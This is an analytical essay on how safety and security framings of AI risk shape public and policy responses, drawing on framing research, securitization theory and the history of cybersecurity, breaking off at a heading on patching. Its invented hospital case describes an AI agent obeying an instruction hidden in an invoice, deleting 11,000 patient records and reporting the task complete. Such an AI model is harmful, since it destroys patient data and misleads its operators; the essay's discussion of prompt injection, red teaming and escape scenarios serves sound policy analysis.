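# Security framing and safety framing of AI risk: how each affects the public and policymakers

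## The two ways of describing AI risk, and how the effect of a description is measured

People who work on AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm, describe it in two main ways. In the *safety framing*, the harm comes from the system itself, which makes errors, pursues goals that nobody intended, or escapes human control. In the strongest versions, the harm is mass death or extinction. In the *security framing*, the harm comes from an opponent, such as a criminal, a terrorist group or a rival state, who attacks AI systems, steals them or turns them into weapons. Since 2023, governments have used both "safety" and "security" in naming public institutes, and some advocates believe that one framing persuades voters and ministers better than the other. Researchers can test this belief, at least in part, but only if they carefully define the two framings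 and what counts as an effect.

In an invented case, a hospital asks an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks without supervision, to free space on a full server. While sorting files, the agent opens a supplier's invoice in which someone outside the hospital has hidden the claim that archived patient folders are duplicates and safe to erase. The agent, which has a password that allows deletion, erases 11,000 patient records, notes that the server now has plenty of room, and reports the task complete.

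Under the security framing, whoever hid the sentence is to blame for this event. The weakness is that the agent follows instructions in the documents it reads, which security engineers call prompt injection. The hospital fixes this by filtering incoming files and removing the agent's permission to delete. The police look for the intruder, and the national cybersecurity agency warns other hospitals about poisoned invoices.

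In the wrong-goal account, the invoice hardly matters. The hospital asked for room on a server, and the agent made room by deleting data, where a clerk given the same request would have phoned to check first. In training, the agent's developers had rewarded it for finishing tasks without checking what it destroyed in the process. The company that trained the agent is therefore to blame, and the remedy is to retrain the agent and test it before anyone sells it again. Responsibility passes to the regulator that licenses medical products, or to an AI regulator if the country has one.

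Every statement in both accounts fits the same server log, but the accounts leave out different facts, and this affects how others should respond. A hospital across town that buys from other suppliers can relax if it hears the break-in account, but it should switch off its own agent if it hears the wrong-goal account.

Some critics think both accounts, especially the wrong-goal account, let people off too lightly. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that saying a model has "gone rogue" blames the machine for something people failed to foresee. People chose the training data, wrote the rules, and, at the hospital, decided that deletion needed no second signature. On this view, the wording of an incident report already largely determines who is blamed.

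### Accident and adversary

Engineers distinguished safety problems from security problems long before AI agents existed. Under the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, a system is safe when it carries no intolerable risk, and risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In computing, a security policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach occurs when the system enters an unauthorised state. Singhal points out that tolerable risk depends on a society's values, while a system's owner writes its security policy.

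In the usual shorthand, safety is about accidents and security is about adversaries. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy channel. Noise may garble the text, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the receiver recomputes and compares. An intelligent eavesdropper could do the same damage to the same message, but the checksum wouldn't reveal it, because the eavesdropper can compute a new one to match the altered text. To detect this, the sender needs a code that only someone with a secret key can compute.

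Safety and security also assess risk differently. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker can trigger it deliberately. Safety engineers can estimate the probability of accidents from past failures, though rare surprises remain. Security engineers plan for the worst case, because an attacker looks for the weakest point and changes tactics when a defence appears. In the nuclear industry, governments negotiated separate treaties on preventing accidents and preventing sabotage, and the safety and security communities developed different rules for sharing information.

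The same rule can address both security and safety. A thief can break the rule *"Refunds above $50 require approval"* by trickery, and a program can break it by mistake. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules for AI agents, uses this example to argue that whether a rule is labelled security or safety depends on the source of risk under consideration, not on its wording. "Do not delete patient records" is the same sort of rule. In the hospital case, an attack on the agent (a security failure) led to patients being harmed (a safety failure).

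Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) proposes that engineers adopt a second word, *anbao*, for security. For example, a carmaker might claim that its self-driving system has a safeguard for every known hazard, even though an attacker could defeat those safeguards by installing a forged software update. Reviewers who treat safety and security as one category may check the list of hazards without asking how the car verifies its updates. The example is plausible, but Zhao doesn't count how many reviews have failed in this way.

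### Wider uses in AI policy

In AI policy, "safety" and "security" are both used much more broadly than engineers define them. Lin and colleagues trace "AI safety" to worries in the mid-2000s about a future superintelligence, when the aim was to protect humanity from a powerful system and little attention went to hackers. A much-cited 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, covered only accidents and treated security as a related field. By 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research, also counted deliberate misuse by criminals and propagandists as a safety problem. Other writers instead treat safety as part of security.

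Singhal finds drift in the opposite direction. The leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and promise safeguards once a model acquires them. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. According to Singhal, these documents are mostly about security despite their titles, because the company sets limits on its model and checks whether the model stays within them, which is policy enforcement. They leave open whether the risk to society as a whole is tolerable. The borrowed definition may not settle the matter, since keeping a model away from dangerous tools does reduce accidents, as Singhal grants.

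Using "safety" and "security" loosely can cause unintended harm. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who lobby for "AI safety" rules and assume these cover hackers, but the officials they lobby have always treated safety and security as separate. The officials write a law that covers only safety, and both sides believe it meets the request.

"AI security" is at least as slippery, and people use it for three different jobs:

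- **Protecting AI systems from attack.** The thing to defend is a working system, such as the hospital's agent. Attackers slip instructions into its input, corrupt the data from which it learns, or coax private information out of it.
- **Using AI to attack or defend other computers.** Here AI is the tool. A model may find flaws in banking software, and either a burglar or the bank's own staff can put it to that use.
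- **Keeping models from being stolen.** The thing to defend is the file of *weights*, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Whoever copies the weights has the model. The likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, and the victim is an AI company.

A company could guard its model weights perfectly and still sell a hospital an agent that follows instructions planted in an invoice. Someone who promises "more AI security" may mean only protecting the weights, which would not help the hospital.

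This range of meanings is recent. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda from the security company Irregular, the RAND research institute and others, describes a field that a decade ago dealt mainly with inputs designed to fool image classifiers and with poisoned training data. It now defines the field to include all three jobs above, along with using information-security techniques to contain AI agents that may themselves be malicious. That addition matters for comparing the two framings because the safety camp's standard fear, an agent that turns against its operators, now also appears on a list of security tasks, with the agent as the attacker.

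### Two kinds of security talk

The security framing has two branches, which lead to different policies. The *cybersecurity framing* describes AI risk in terms of attackers, vulnerabilities, patches and red teams (people whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses). The attacker can be anybody, and engineers routinely find holes, close them, tell others and expect to find more. The *national-security framing* describes AI risk as a danger to the state from rival powers, terrorists or organised crime, and the state responds with tools such as intelligence services, secrecy, export controls and deterrence.

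Gekker and colleagues keep to the cybersecurity sense and place AI's wider role in national strategy outside their main scope. Yet when 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored the field's tasks at their workshop, they scored a national strategy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI highest for importance. This boundary is hard to maintain in practice. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that two AI models sorting 883 policy documents by theme disagreed most over whether a document belonged under "safety and security" or "national security". Documents about cybersecurity often scored high on both.

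The legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that national-security framing has a political effect of its own. In its account, once officials equate a lead in AI with the nation's safety, a choice among several reasonable policies becomes a yes-or-no question about survival, and regulation looks like surrender. The article cites submissions in which AI companies used this language when the US government asked for advice on its AI plans. The submissions show that companies thought the language useful, but not how many officials it influenced.

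### Frames

Research on how descriptions work takes much of its vocabulary from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), an article by the communication scholar Robert Entman. He defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, that is, easier to notice and remember. A frame usually does this to define a problem, identify its causes, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American news, which identified certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheist aggressors, and recommended support for the other side.

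The hospital's lost records look like this in Entman's scheme:

| | Safety framing | Cybersecurity framing | National-security framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A product that destroys what its users need | An agent open to outside commands | An attack on a public service |
| Cause | Careless training | A hidden instruction and an overly powerful password | A foreign intelligence service |
| Moral judgement | The developer was negligent | The intruder is a criminal, the hospital lax | A hostile act by another state |
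| Remedy | Retrain, test before sale, withdraw | Filter, restrict, prosecute | Identify the state, retaliate, classify the details |

The right-hand column relies on a fact that is not in the server log, namely that a foreign service hid the sentence. Two descriptions can reword the same facts, which political scientists call *equivalence framing*, or stress different facts, which they call *emphasis framing*. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction.

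The classic example of rewording is a disease problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told 152 students that an unusual disease threatened to kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the two, 72 percent chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with different wording. Under program C, 400 people would die, while under program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 22 percent chose C and 78 percent chose D.

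Programs A and C are the same, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and so are B and D. The gamble saves 200 people on average (one third of 600), the same number as the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. The word "saved" encourages people to count gains from zero survivors, while "die" encourages them to count losses from zero deaths. Each additional life saved adds a little less to the sense of gain than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Each additional death likewise adds a little less to the sense of loss, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. The researchers saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so education does not reliably prevent it.

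This is a *framing effect* in the strict sense, a change in choices caused by the description while the facts stay the same. Entman's example of the looser kind comes from surveys about AIDS. When a question stressed civil liberties, a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with the disease, and when it stressed public health, a majority supported mandatory testing. Testing affects both liberty and health, and the questions changed which of them people had in mind rather than restating the same fact in different words. Entman adds that someone with firm convictions about liberty may reject testing however the question is worded.

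Nearly all comparisons of safety and security language about AI use descriptions that differ in content as well as wording. For example, "A rival state may steal this model" and "this model may escape its operators' control" are different claims, and either could be true without the other. A person who changes their mind after reading one of them may be responding to new information, so the change does not by itself show that people are easy to manipulate.

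### When an issue becomes a matter of survival

The political scientist Ole Wæver set out a related theory from international relations in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). He treats "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying the word does something, as making a promise does. A state representative who applies it to a development "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it", which is an extreme effect for a description to have. Wæver did not think this was always an improvement, because talk of security brings in images of threat and defence, gives the state the leading role, and offers rulers a way to take control of an issue.

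Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), turned this into a method for separating *securitization* from ordinary politicization, in which an issue becomes a subject of public debate. In their method, securitization requires an actor who speaks, something whose survival is under threat (the *referent object*), an audience that must accept the claim, and emergency measures that the acceptance makes possible. Suppose that after the hospital incident a health minister tells parliament that hostile AI agents threaten the survival of the nation, and asks for the power to shut down any model by decree. The minister is the actor, the nation is the referent object, parliament is the audience and the decree is the emergency measure. If parliament rejects the claim, the minister has made a securitizing move but has not securitized the issue.

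Securitization is different from the security framing, despite the similar names. A technician who patches a server talks about security without asking for emergency powers. A campaigner who warns that AI may end the human race uses safety language but fits securitization theory well, because the referent object is humanity, the threat is extinction, and the campaigner may ask for measures that no parliament would pass in calm times.

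The theory's weak point is its account of the audience. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, finds that the original formulation leaves unclear who the audience is and how a researcher would recognise its assent. There may also be several audiences at once. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough to go to war. Opinion polls alone would have suggested that the securitizing move had failed.

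### Three kinds of evidence

**Randomised survey experiments** are the best way to learn whether words alone change opinion. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and compare their answers. The groups are similar in age, politics and temperament, apart from small chance differences, so any larger difference in their answers can be attributed to the text. With two groups of about 150, as in the disease problem, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 11 percentage points only one time in twenty. Tversky and Kahneman found a gap of 50 points.

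A more elaborate type, the *conjoint experiment*, shows people pairs of imaginary policies whose features vary at random and asks them to choose. The random variation makes their choices strong evidence of how the features affect support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people on average preferred rules that put safety above innovation. The same study found that people who see AI as a high risk are more in favour of regulating it, but this is only a correlation, because perceived risk was not assigned at random. Another trait, such as a general distrust of new technology, could explain both attitudes.

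Even well-run experiments have limits. If the security text mentions China and the safety text does not, researchers cannot tell how much of the difference in responses comes from the word "security". Participants usually read one short text with no opposing argument, whereas in politics, as Entman stresses, rival camps compete to impose their frames. An effect may also fade within days. The most important limit for questions of law is that survey respondents seldom write bills, and a shift in their answers may never influence anyone who does.

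**Analysis of texts** covers the people whom surveys miss. Researchers collect speeches, laws or newspaper articles and record which frames occur, how often and who uses them. The result depends on the rules for classifying texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares how AI models and human readers classify texts, includes such a rule for climate change. A text counts as securitizing if it describes climate in terms of security, conflict or instability, or as a matter for the UN Security Council. A text that warns of existential harm without calling for any security body to act counts as borderline. Much talk of extinction from AI would also be borderline under this rule, so two teams with slightly different rules could report opposite trends. Simple word counts can also miss differences in how the same words are used. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional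 Realities* (2026) maps how concepts connect in official AI documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and finds that all three use words such as "safety" and "risk" but embed them in quite different systems of regulation.

Even a perfect count of frames does not show influence because, as Entman warns, a frame may appear in a text without affecting the audience's thinking. Cause may also run the other way, with people choosing a description because they already want a certain outcome. The climate study behind the sorting rule above found that the permanent members of the Security Council are the most likely to describe climate change as a security matter, and attributed this to their interests, since that description moves the issue to a body they control.

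**Before-and-after comparison of institutions** covers budgets, staff, published work and legal powers before and after a change in wording, such as Britain's 2025 renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Unlike surveys and word counts, it provides evidence about real decisions, but this evidence is also the easiest to misread. Governments seldom change only a name. A new minister may arrive, priorities may shift or a frightening incident may make the news around the same time, and the new name may announce a decision that officials made for other reasons. Work that grows after the renaming may have been growing before it. Scholars of securitization also had difficulty when one of them proposed treating a policy change as the sign that an audience had accepted a threat, because policies change by degrees and no one could say how much change was enough.

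To help judge whether new wording caused an institution to change, a researcher can check whether the change began before the new wording, and whether a similar institution that kept its old name also changed. The second check is often weak because there are only a handful of government AI institutes. A memo in which an official gives the wording as the reason for a decision would be better evidence than either check, but governments rarely publish such memos.

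## An earlier case: how computer security became national security

Computer security allows a before-and-after comparison over decades. Around 1990 it was a branch of engineering whose practitioners tried to write programs with few serious bugs and to keep intruders out. In 2009 President Barack Obama called it "one of the most serious economic and national security challenges" facing the United States. According to an essay in Boston Review, a think-tank report from the same period ranked the danger alongside weapons of mass destruction.

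The technical and national security framings of computer security overlapped from the start. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) traces the term "cyber security" to *Computers at Risk*, a 1991 report by an American board of computer scientists. The board defined security as an engineer would, as protecting data from unwanted disclosure, change or destruction and protecting the machines themselves. But it also warned that a terrorist might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb", and that the country's luck was about to run out. It complained that most people had no feeling for the danger. Eleven years later, in a report subtitled *Pay Now or Pay Later*, the same board complained that little had changed.

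### Two meanings of computer security

In her 2005 article *Where Computer Security Meets National Security*, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum distinguished *technical computer security* from what she calls *cybersecurity*. Brey (2007) summarises the contrast in *Ethical Aspects of Information Security and Privacy*. Technical computer security protects the private interests of the people and organisations that own and use computers. The owners and their engineers defend the data against anyone who would read, alter, delete or block it. Cybersecurity protects the nation-state, at first from terrorists and later from almost any threat to public order, including viruses, child pornography and racist websites. The state runs this defence, and it wants to be able to get into computers as well as protect them.

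The terms can mislead, because many engineers now say "cybersecurity" when they mean Nissenbaum's technical computer security. Her "cybersecurity" is the national-security framing.

The two conceptions sometimes call for opposite measures. A national security official may want every email program to include a way for the authorities to read a suspected terrorist's encrypted messages. A security engineer would see this as a vulnerability, since a thief who finds it can use it too. Brey writes that after the September 11 attacks in 2001, governments tried to outlaw some forms of encryption and to have the internet rebuilt for easier eavesdropping, which made computers less secure against the governments themselves.

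*Computer Security* (Nissenbaum, Friedman and Felten, 2001) explains why the measures differ, using the example of a dangerous neighbourhood. Residents can make themselves less vulnerable by fitting metal doors and stronger locks, or they can reduce the threat with round-the-clock surveillance and strip searches of anyone who looks suspicious. Both might reduce burglaries, but the residents pay for the doors, while the surveillance and searches can affect anyone who walks past. Once officials present a danger as a threat to the survival of the state, the searches become much easier to defend.

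A broken computer, though, matters mainly to its owner. To make it matter to the nation, speakers had to argue that electricity, banking, health care and the armed forces all ran on computers. Companies also argued that whatever threatened their business threatened the economy, and so the national interest. In 2001, a Senate committee approved raising the budget of FBI units that fought "digital piracy" and hacking from $4 million to $10 million. Nissenbaum and colleagues saw this as a sign that such arguments were working, and it meant that copyright owners were benefiting from an argument about national defence.

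### Disaster, daily life and experts

In 1998 the founders of securitization theory, which describes how an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, cited the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempt to create such a threat that had little effect. They thought hacking had "no cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum replied eleven years later that the attempt had clearly succeeded. They pointed to President Clinton's 1996 commission on critical infrastructure, the inclusion of cybersecurity in the new Department of Homeland Security, President Bush's national strategy of 2003, and a cyber defence centre that NATO backed in Estonia in 2008. They attribute the success partly to three habits of argument that are unusually strong in this field.

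One is the imagined chain of disasters, which Hansen and Nissenbaum call *hypersecuritization*. A network fails, and power, trains, banks and the army fail with it, almost simultaneously. In 1996 the RAND research institute ran an exercise in which Russians looted Western banks online, viruses crashed planes and trains, and the power failed at airbases. A business magazine said in June 2001 that "six months from now" China might invade Taiwan, disrupt the New York stock exchanges, close Chicago's main airport and open the spillway of the Grand Coulee Dam. Nothing of the kind had happened before. Cold War planners also described a war that nobody had fought, but they could point to Hiroshima. People who warned of cyber disaster had to borrow a precedent, usually Pearl Harbor. Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that, without a precedent, critics can call the warnings exaggerated but can't show that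 the disaster is impossible, and its size makes ignoring it look reckless.

The appeal to ordinary users works differently because cyber threats such as scam emails and stolen card numbers are part of daily life, whereas nuclear war would end it. Somebody whose credit card has been abused online may find RAND's bank robbers easier to believe in. Officials also enlist users, as Bush's strategy did when it asked each American to secure the part of cyberspace they owned. Attackers can take over a neglected home computer and launch attacks through it, so careless users endanger everyone else. FBI officials even suggested licensing computer owners, as drivers are licensed.

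The remaining habit is deference to technical experts, or *technification*. Few voters or ministers understand how an attack works, methods change quickly, and companies and armies keep much of the evidence secret. Experts therefore speak with unusual authority, and their advice sounds neutral even when it settles a political question, such as how much of people's mail the state may read. Combined with talk of emergency, this removes the subject from ordinary debate as both too urgent and too technical. Some critics now make a similar complaint about the word "cybersecurity" in AI policy.

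### Estonia, 2007

Hansen and Nissenbaum apply their account to an episode that newspapers called the first war in cyberspace. In the spring of 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from a park in Tallinn, the capital, to a military graveyard. Many members of the ethnic Russian minority saw the move as a threat to their standing in the country. In the demonstrations that followed, police arrested 1,300 people, about a hundred people were injured and one died. The conflict then moved online. Attackers used thousands of computers at once to send Estonian websites more requests than they could answer, a technique called a *distributed denial-of-service attack*. The sites of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks went down.

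Estonian ministers presented this as an attack on the country's independence, and NATO was the audience they most needed to persuade. The defence minister spoke of "a national security situation", and the head of the country's cyber-defence committee called it a kind of terrorism. The exceptional measure available was Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which the allies treat an attack on one member as an attack on all.

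The attacks on Estonia had much of what a convincing alarm needs. Estonians could not bank, read the news online or reach public offices, so foreign readers could picture the same thing happening to them. Computer experts supplied striking figures, such as attacks from about 50 countries. But the damage did not cascade. The attackers never got into the systems that run electricity or traffic, and, as the *Daily Mail* noted, nobody in Estonia died. The government also could not prove who was responsible. It said it had traced some of the traffic to addresses in the Russian president's administration, and Russian officials answered that hackers could easily have used those addresses to make trouble.

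NATO sent specialists, as did the European Union and the Pentagon, but it did not invoke Article 5. Over the next year it adopted a cyber defence policy, created an authority to manage it and supported the centre in Tallinn. Hansen and Nissenbaum think the Estonians received this help because fifteen years of disaster scenarios had prepared the audience. That is plausible, but the attacks were real, and NATO might have responded to a small ally's banks and parliament going offline almost however the attacks were described. There is no similar attack that a government described calmly to compare with this one.

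The government's account in the international press left out the complaints of Russian-speaking Estonians, which had started the conflict. A few weeks later, in early June, 20,000 people in Denmark went without their medicines because a server at the Danish Medicines Agency broke down. Hansen and Nissenbaum mention this only to show how much everyone depends on computers. The harm to ordinary people was arguably worse than in Estonia, but there was no enemy, so there was nothing for an alliance to do.

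### The "cyber Pearl Harbor" speech

The most famous warning came on October 11, 2012, when the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, spoke to business executives in New York. His speech, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), began with incidents that had already happened. Denial-of-service attacks had disrupted the websites of large American banks. A virus called Shamoon had wiped more than 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and a similar attack had hit a gas company in Qatar. Intruders had got into the control systems of some American infrastructure.

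Panetta then warned that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate city water or shut down the power grid. Several such attacks at once, combined with a physical assault, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would kill people and paralyse the country, he said. He called the time "a pre-9/11 moment" and asked Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012. He also wanted operators of power plants, pipelines and waterworks to meet baseline standards, and companies to be able to share threat information with the government without fear of lawsuits.

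The phrase was already old by then, as Republican congressman Curt Weldon had said in 1999 that an electronic Pearl Harbor was a question of when, not if. Husick and Turzanski (2012), in *Why "Cyber Pearl Harbor" Won't Be Like Pearl Harbor At All*, called the speech "embarrassingly late" and said it lacked both reality and imagination. Other critics object to cyber-doom warnings in general. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* compares such scenarios with the history of technology and research on real disasters, judges them unrealistic, and argues that they push policy towards central control and the military. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024), written after a British minister's speech about Russian attacks, adds that alarm helps Russia, whose information operations aim to make Western countries look fragile.

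The speech failed to get the Cybersecurity Act passed. The bill had already stalled, and the Senate blocked it again a month later. Stone, in *How Leon Panetta's 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' warning shaped Cyber Command*, credits the warning with helping to shape American strategy and the mission of Cyber Command, the military body for operations in computer networks. That may be right, but Panetta told the audience that the department had founded Cyber Command three years earlier and was already spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity. The speech cannot have caused either, though the many earlier warnings in the same style may have contributed to both.

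### What the warnings did to those who heard them

For decades, politicians have said that cyberattacks will cause public panic. Elcano Royal Institute's *Understanding public reactions to cybersecurity incidents* notes that researchers have seldom examined this claim. The political scientist Ryan Shandler, interviewed in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), has repeatedly found that people are terrified of cyberattacks, because they don't understand them or know who is behind them. He says that even a minor attack can change how people see the world.

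In 2013 the National Geographic Channel showed *American Blackout*, a fictional documentary about a cyberattack that cuts off electricity across the United States. In the best-known study of doom warnings, Lawson and colleagues analysed what people tweeted as they watched, and published the results in 2016 as "the cyber-doom effect". According to Hochegger's *Does Fear Work*, some viewers felt new urgency about protection, while many others sounded fatalistic and helpless. This result is weak evidence against catastrophe language, though critics of such language often rely on it. The study had no random assignment or comparison group, and people who tweet during a disaster film are an unusual sample. It is also hard to tell from a gloomy tweet which laws its writer would support.

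The finding fits *protection motivation theory*, from health psychology, which holds that people facing a threat weigh how serious and close it is against whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can't, they deny the danger or stop thinking about it. Viewers can protect their accounts by turning on a second login step, but they can't repair the national grid.

Research on frightening messages in general gives more support for using them. In 2015 Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants, that compared people who saw a fear message with a valid comparison group. According to Hochegger, they found that such messages usually increase compliance with the advice they give, and that the gain levels off as the fear gets stronger. Panetta's listeners had less advice to follow, since most of it was for Congress. The evidence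 within computer security is less clear. In *Cyber Security Fear Appeals*, Renaud and Dupuis (2019) found that study designs and reported success varied so much that they could hardly derive recommendations.

A real attack is a better test than a film. *Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. People who already saw cyberattacks as threatening felt significantly more threatened afterwards, while people who had thought them harmless became more convinced of that. Random error in the answers can't easily explain this, because it tends to make extreme answers more moderate when people are asked again. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so it can't isolate the effect of the attack, and it didn't test reactions to a speech. Still, if people interpret an attack through their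 earlier beliefs, they probably interpret an official's description of it the same way. The public's average view could then change little while the two groups moved further apart.

None of this tells us whether doom language wins support for a particular policy among people who did not favour it already.

### What the national-security framing brought, and what it pushed aside

The field gained a great deal. Besides the commission, the strategy and the military command, it got steady funding, even "in an era of fiscal restraint", as Panetta said. Presidents also paid attention to cybersecurity and raised it in meetings with foreign governments.

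Treating computer security as national security also brought secrecy. In 1999 Richard Clarke, the White House adviser on infrastructure, told a magazine that foreign governments were planning to go after American systems and that this was all he could say on an unclassified basis. He may well have been right, but nobody outside government could check. In a 2005 article that Hansen and Nissenbaum quote, Nissenbaum wrote that, as a result, ordinary people following the debate learn that officials withhold much and that published estimates of damage may be wildly too high or too low.

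The United States adopted information sharing because private companies owned most of the infrastructure. At a White House briefing in January 2000, Commerce Secretary William Daley said that companies owned 95 percent of it and that no army or police force could guard it all. Under the American policy of partnership, companies would tell the government about attacks and the government would protect them from lawsuits over sharing that information. Congress passed a law to that effect in 2015. The Internet Governance Project's *Cyber security for people or nations* (2009) argues instead that if private operators hold most of the ability to manage the risk, it makes little sense to think about the problem as a rivalry between states.

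Privacy is the clearest loss. Governments justified wiretapping, compulsory storage of phone and email records, and limits on encryption as national defence. In Nissenbaum's technical conception of computer security, each of these is a breach of confidentiality, whoever commits it.

The national-security framing's effect on product liability is harder to establish. In 1999 hackers were already blaming break-ins on software vendors that rushed products to market full of holes. An account that starts with a foreign enemy presents the vendor as another victim, and asking citizens to secure their own computers shifts some of the burden to customers. Panetta wanted baseline standards for companies that run infrastructure but did not mention the companies that sell them faulty software. Vendors had been disclaiming responsibility in their licences since the 1980s, though, so the framing can at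 most have helped preserve an existing arrangement.

### Whether the threat deserved it

Defenders of the framing say that it described the world correctly. The security specialist Dan Geer argues in the first volume of the *Harvard National Security Journal* that American power depends on information technology, so insecure technology is "the paramount national security risk". The attacks Panetta cited in his speech had happened, and Russian hackers later attacked Ukraine's power grid. The response also did not look much like emergency rule. Bush's strategy said that the federal government should not intrude into homes, universities and small businesses to secure their networks, and Panetta promised that the military would not monitor citizens' computers. Geer also admits that security requires trade-offs, and doubts that any other field faces such hard ones.

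Sceptics accept that the threat exists but dispute its size. Gartzke, in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, argues that cyberwar alone can't conquer territory and can seldom force a government to give in, so states will mostly use it alongside conventional force. Eichensehr (2022), in *Ukraine, Cyberattacks, and the Lessons for International Law*, noted that cyber operations seemed to play only a limited part in the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, contrary to many expectations.

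Defenders of the warnings can answer that the warnings led to funding for the defences that prevented the disaster. This may be true, but it is very hard to test, because a decade without a disaster is consistent with both explanations. The sceptics' evidence undermines the scenario of sudden national paralysis, but not the case for routine protection against theft, sabotage and extortion.

### What carries over to AI

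Warnings that AI could cause extinction, like the earlier warnings about computer security, describe a disaster that has not happened. In both debates, some people say the warnings are exaggerated, and others say nobody can rule the disaster out. Private companies also own the systems in both cases and know the most about them, and politicians depend on experts whose evidence they can't assess.

The main difference between the two cases is where the harm can come from. In the national-security account of computing, the computer was the thing to defend and the danger came from attackers. Specialists also knew that computers could create dangerous situations by themselves, as the Danish server did, and in the mid-1990s Hundley and Anderson used the term "cyberspace safety" for this category. It got little attention in official strategy, which promised that computers might one day be as dependable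 as the lights or the water. With AI, this kind of danger is central, and it takes a stronger form than a server failure. The fear is that an advanced system could pursue a goal its makers did not intend and work around their attempts to correct it. Keeping foreign spies away from such a system would not change its goal.

A bank under attack is a victim, so it seems fair to shield it from lawsuits when it reports the attack. An AI developer may be both the victim of a theft and the maker of a harmful product, and a legal shield written for the theft could also protect it from lawsuits over the product. Secrecy raises a similar problem. Hiding a weakness in the power grid keeps it from attackers, but hiding a model's bad behaviour also keeps it from the outside researchers and regulators who might get it fixed.

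A developer can test a warning about AI by putting a model in a closed environment and watching whether it deceives its operators or tries to escape, whereas nobody could stage a cyber Pearl Harbor to see whether that scenario was realistic. Warnings about AI can therefore gain or lose support before any disaster happens, provided that the testers publish their results.

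## Red teams and patches: security words applied to AI behaviour

The term *red team* comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

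Armies later used red teams to find faults in their own plans. After its analysts failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing opinion. After the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon created formal red-team units, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question assumptions.

Red teaming became narrower in computer security. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending red teams to attack classified American systems as an intruder would, and in the 1990s "tiger teams" of hired experts did similar work for other organisations. These teams may test locks and staff as well as software, but they usually start once the system exists and look for ways in. Majumdar and colleagues regret this change and think a red team should start before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the project makes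 sense.

By one account, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had served in the military or worked in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The term had been used for breaking into computers, and it now also covered getting a chatbot to say something harmful.

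### The definition of October 2023

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made "red teaming" an official term. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) counted eight mentions of it in the order. The order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often carried out with the developer and under controlled conditions. Dedicated teams would usually use adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, limitations, and ways to misuse the system.

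The method in this definition comes from security, but most of the flaws it finds can occur without an attacker. Under the order, a chatbot that gives worse loan advice to customers with foreign names has a "flaw" even if no one is trying to misuse it.

The definition lost its official force when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but researchers kept using it. Majumdar and colleagues adopted almost the same wording as their working definition in July 2025, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) credits the order, along with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with making red teaming a key part of AI evaluation.

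### How a patch works in ordinary software

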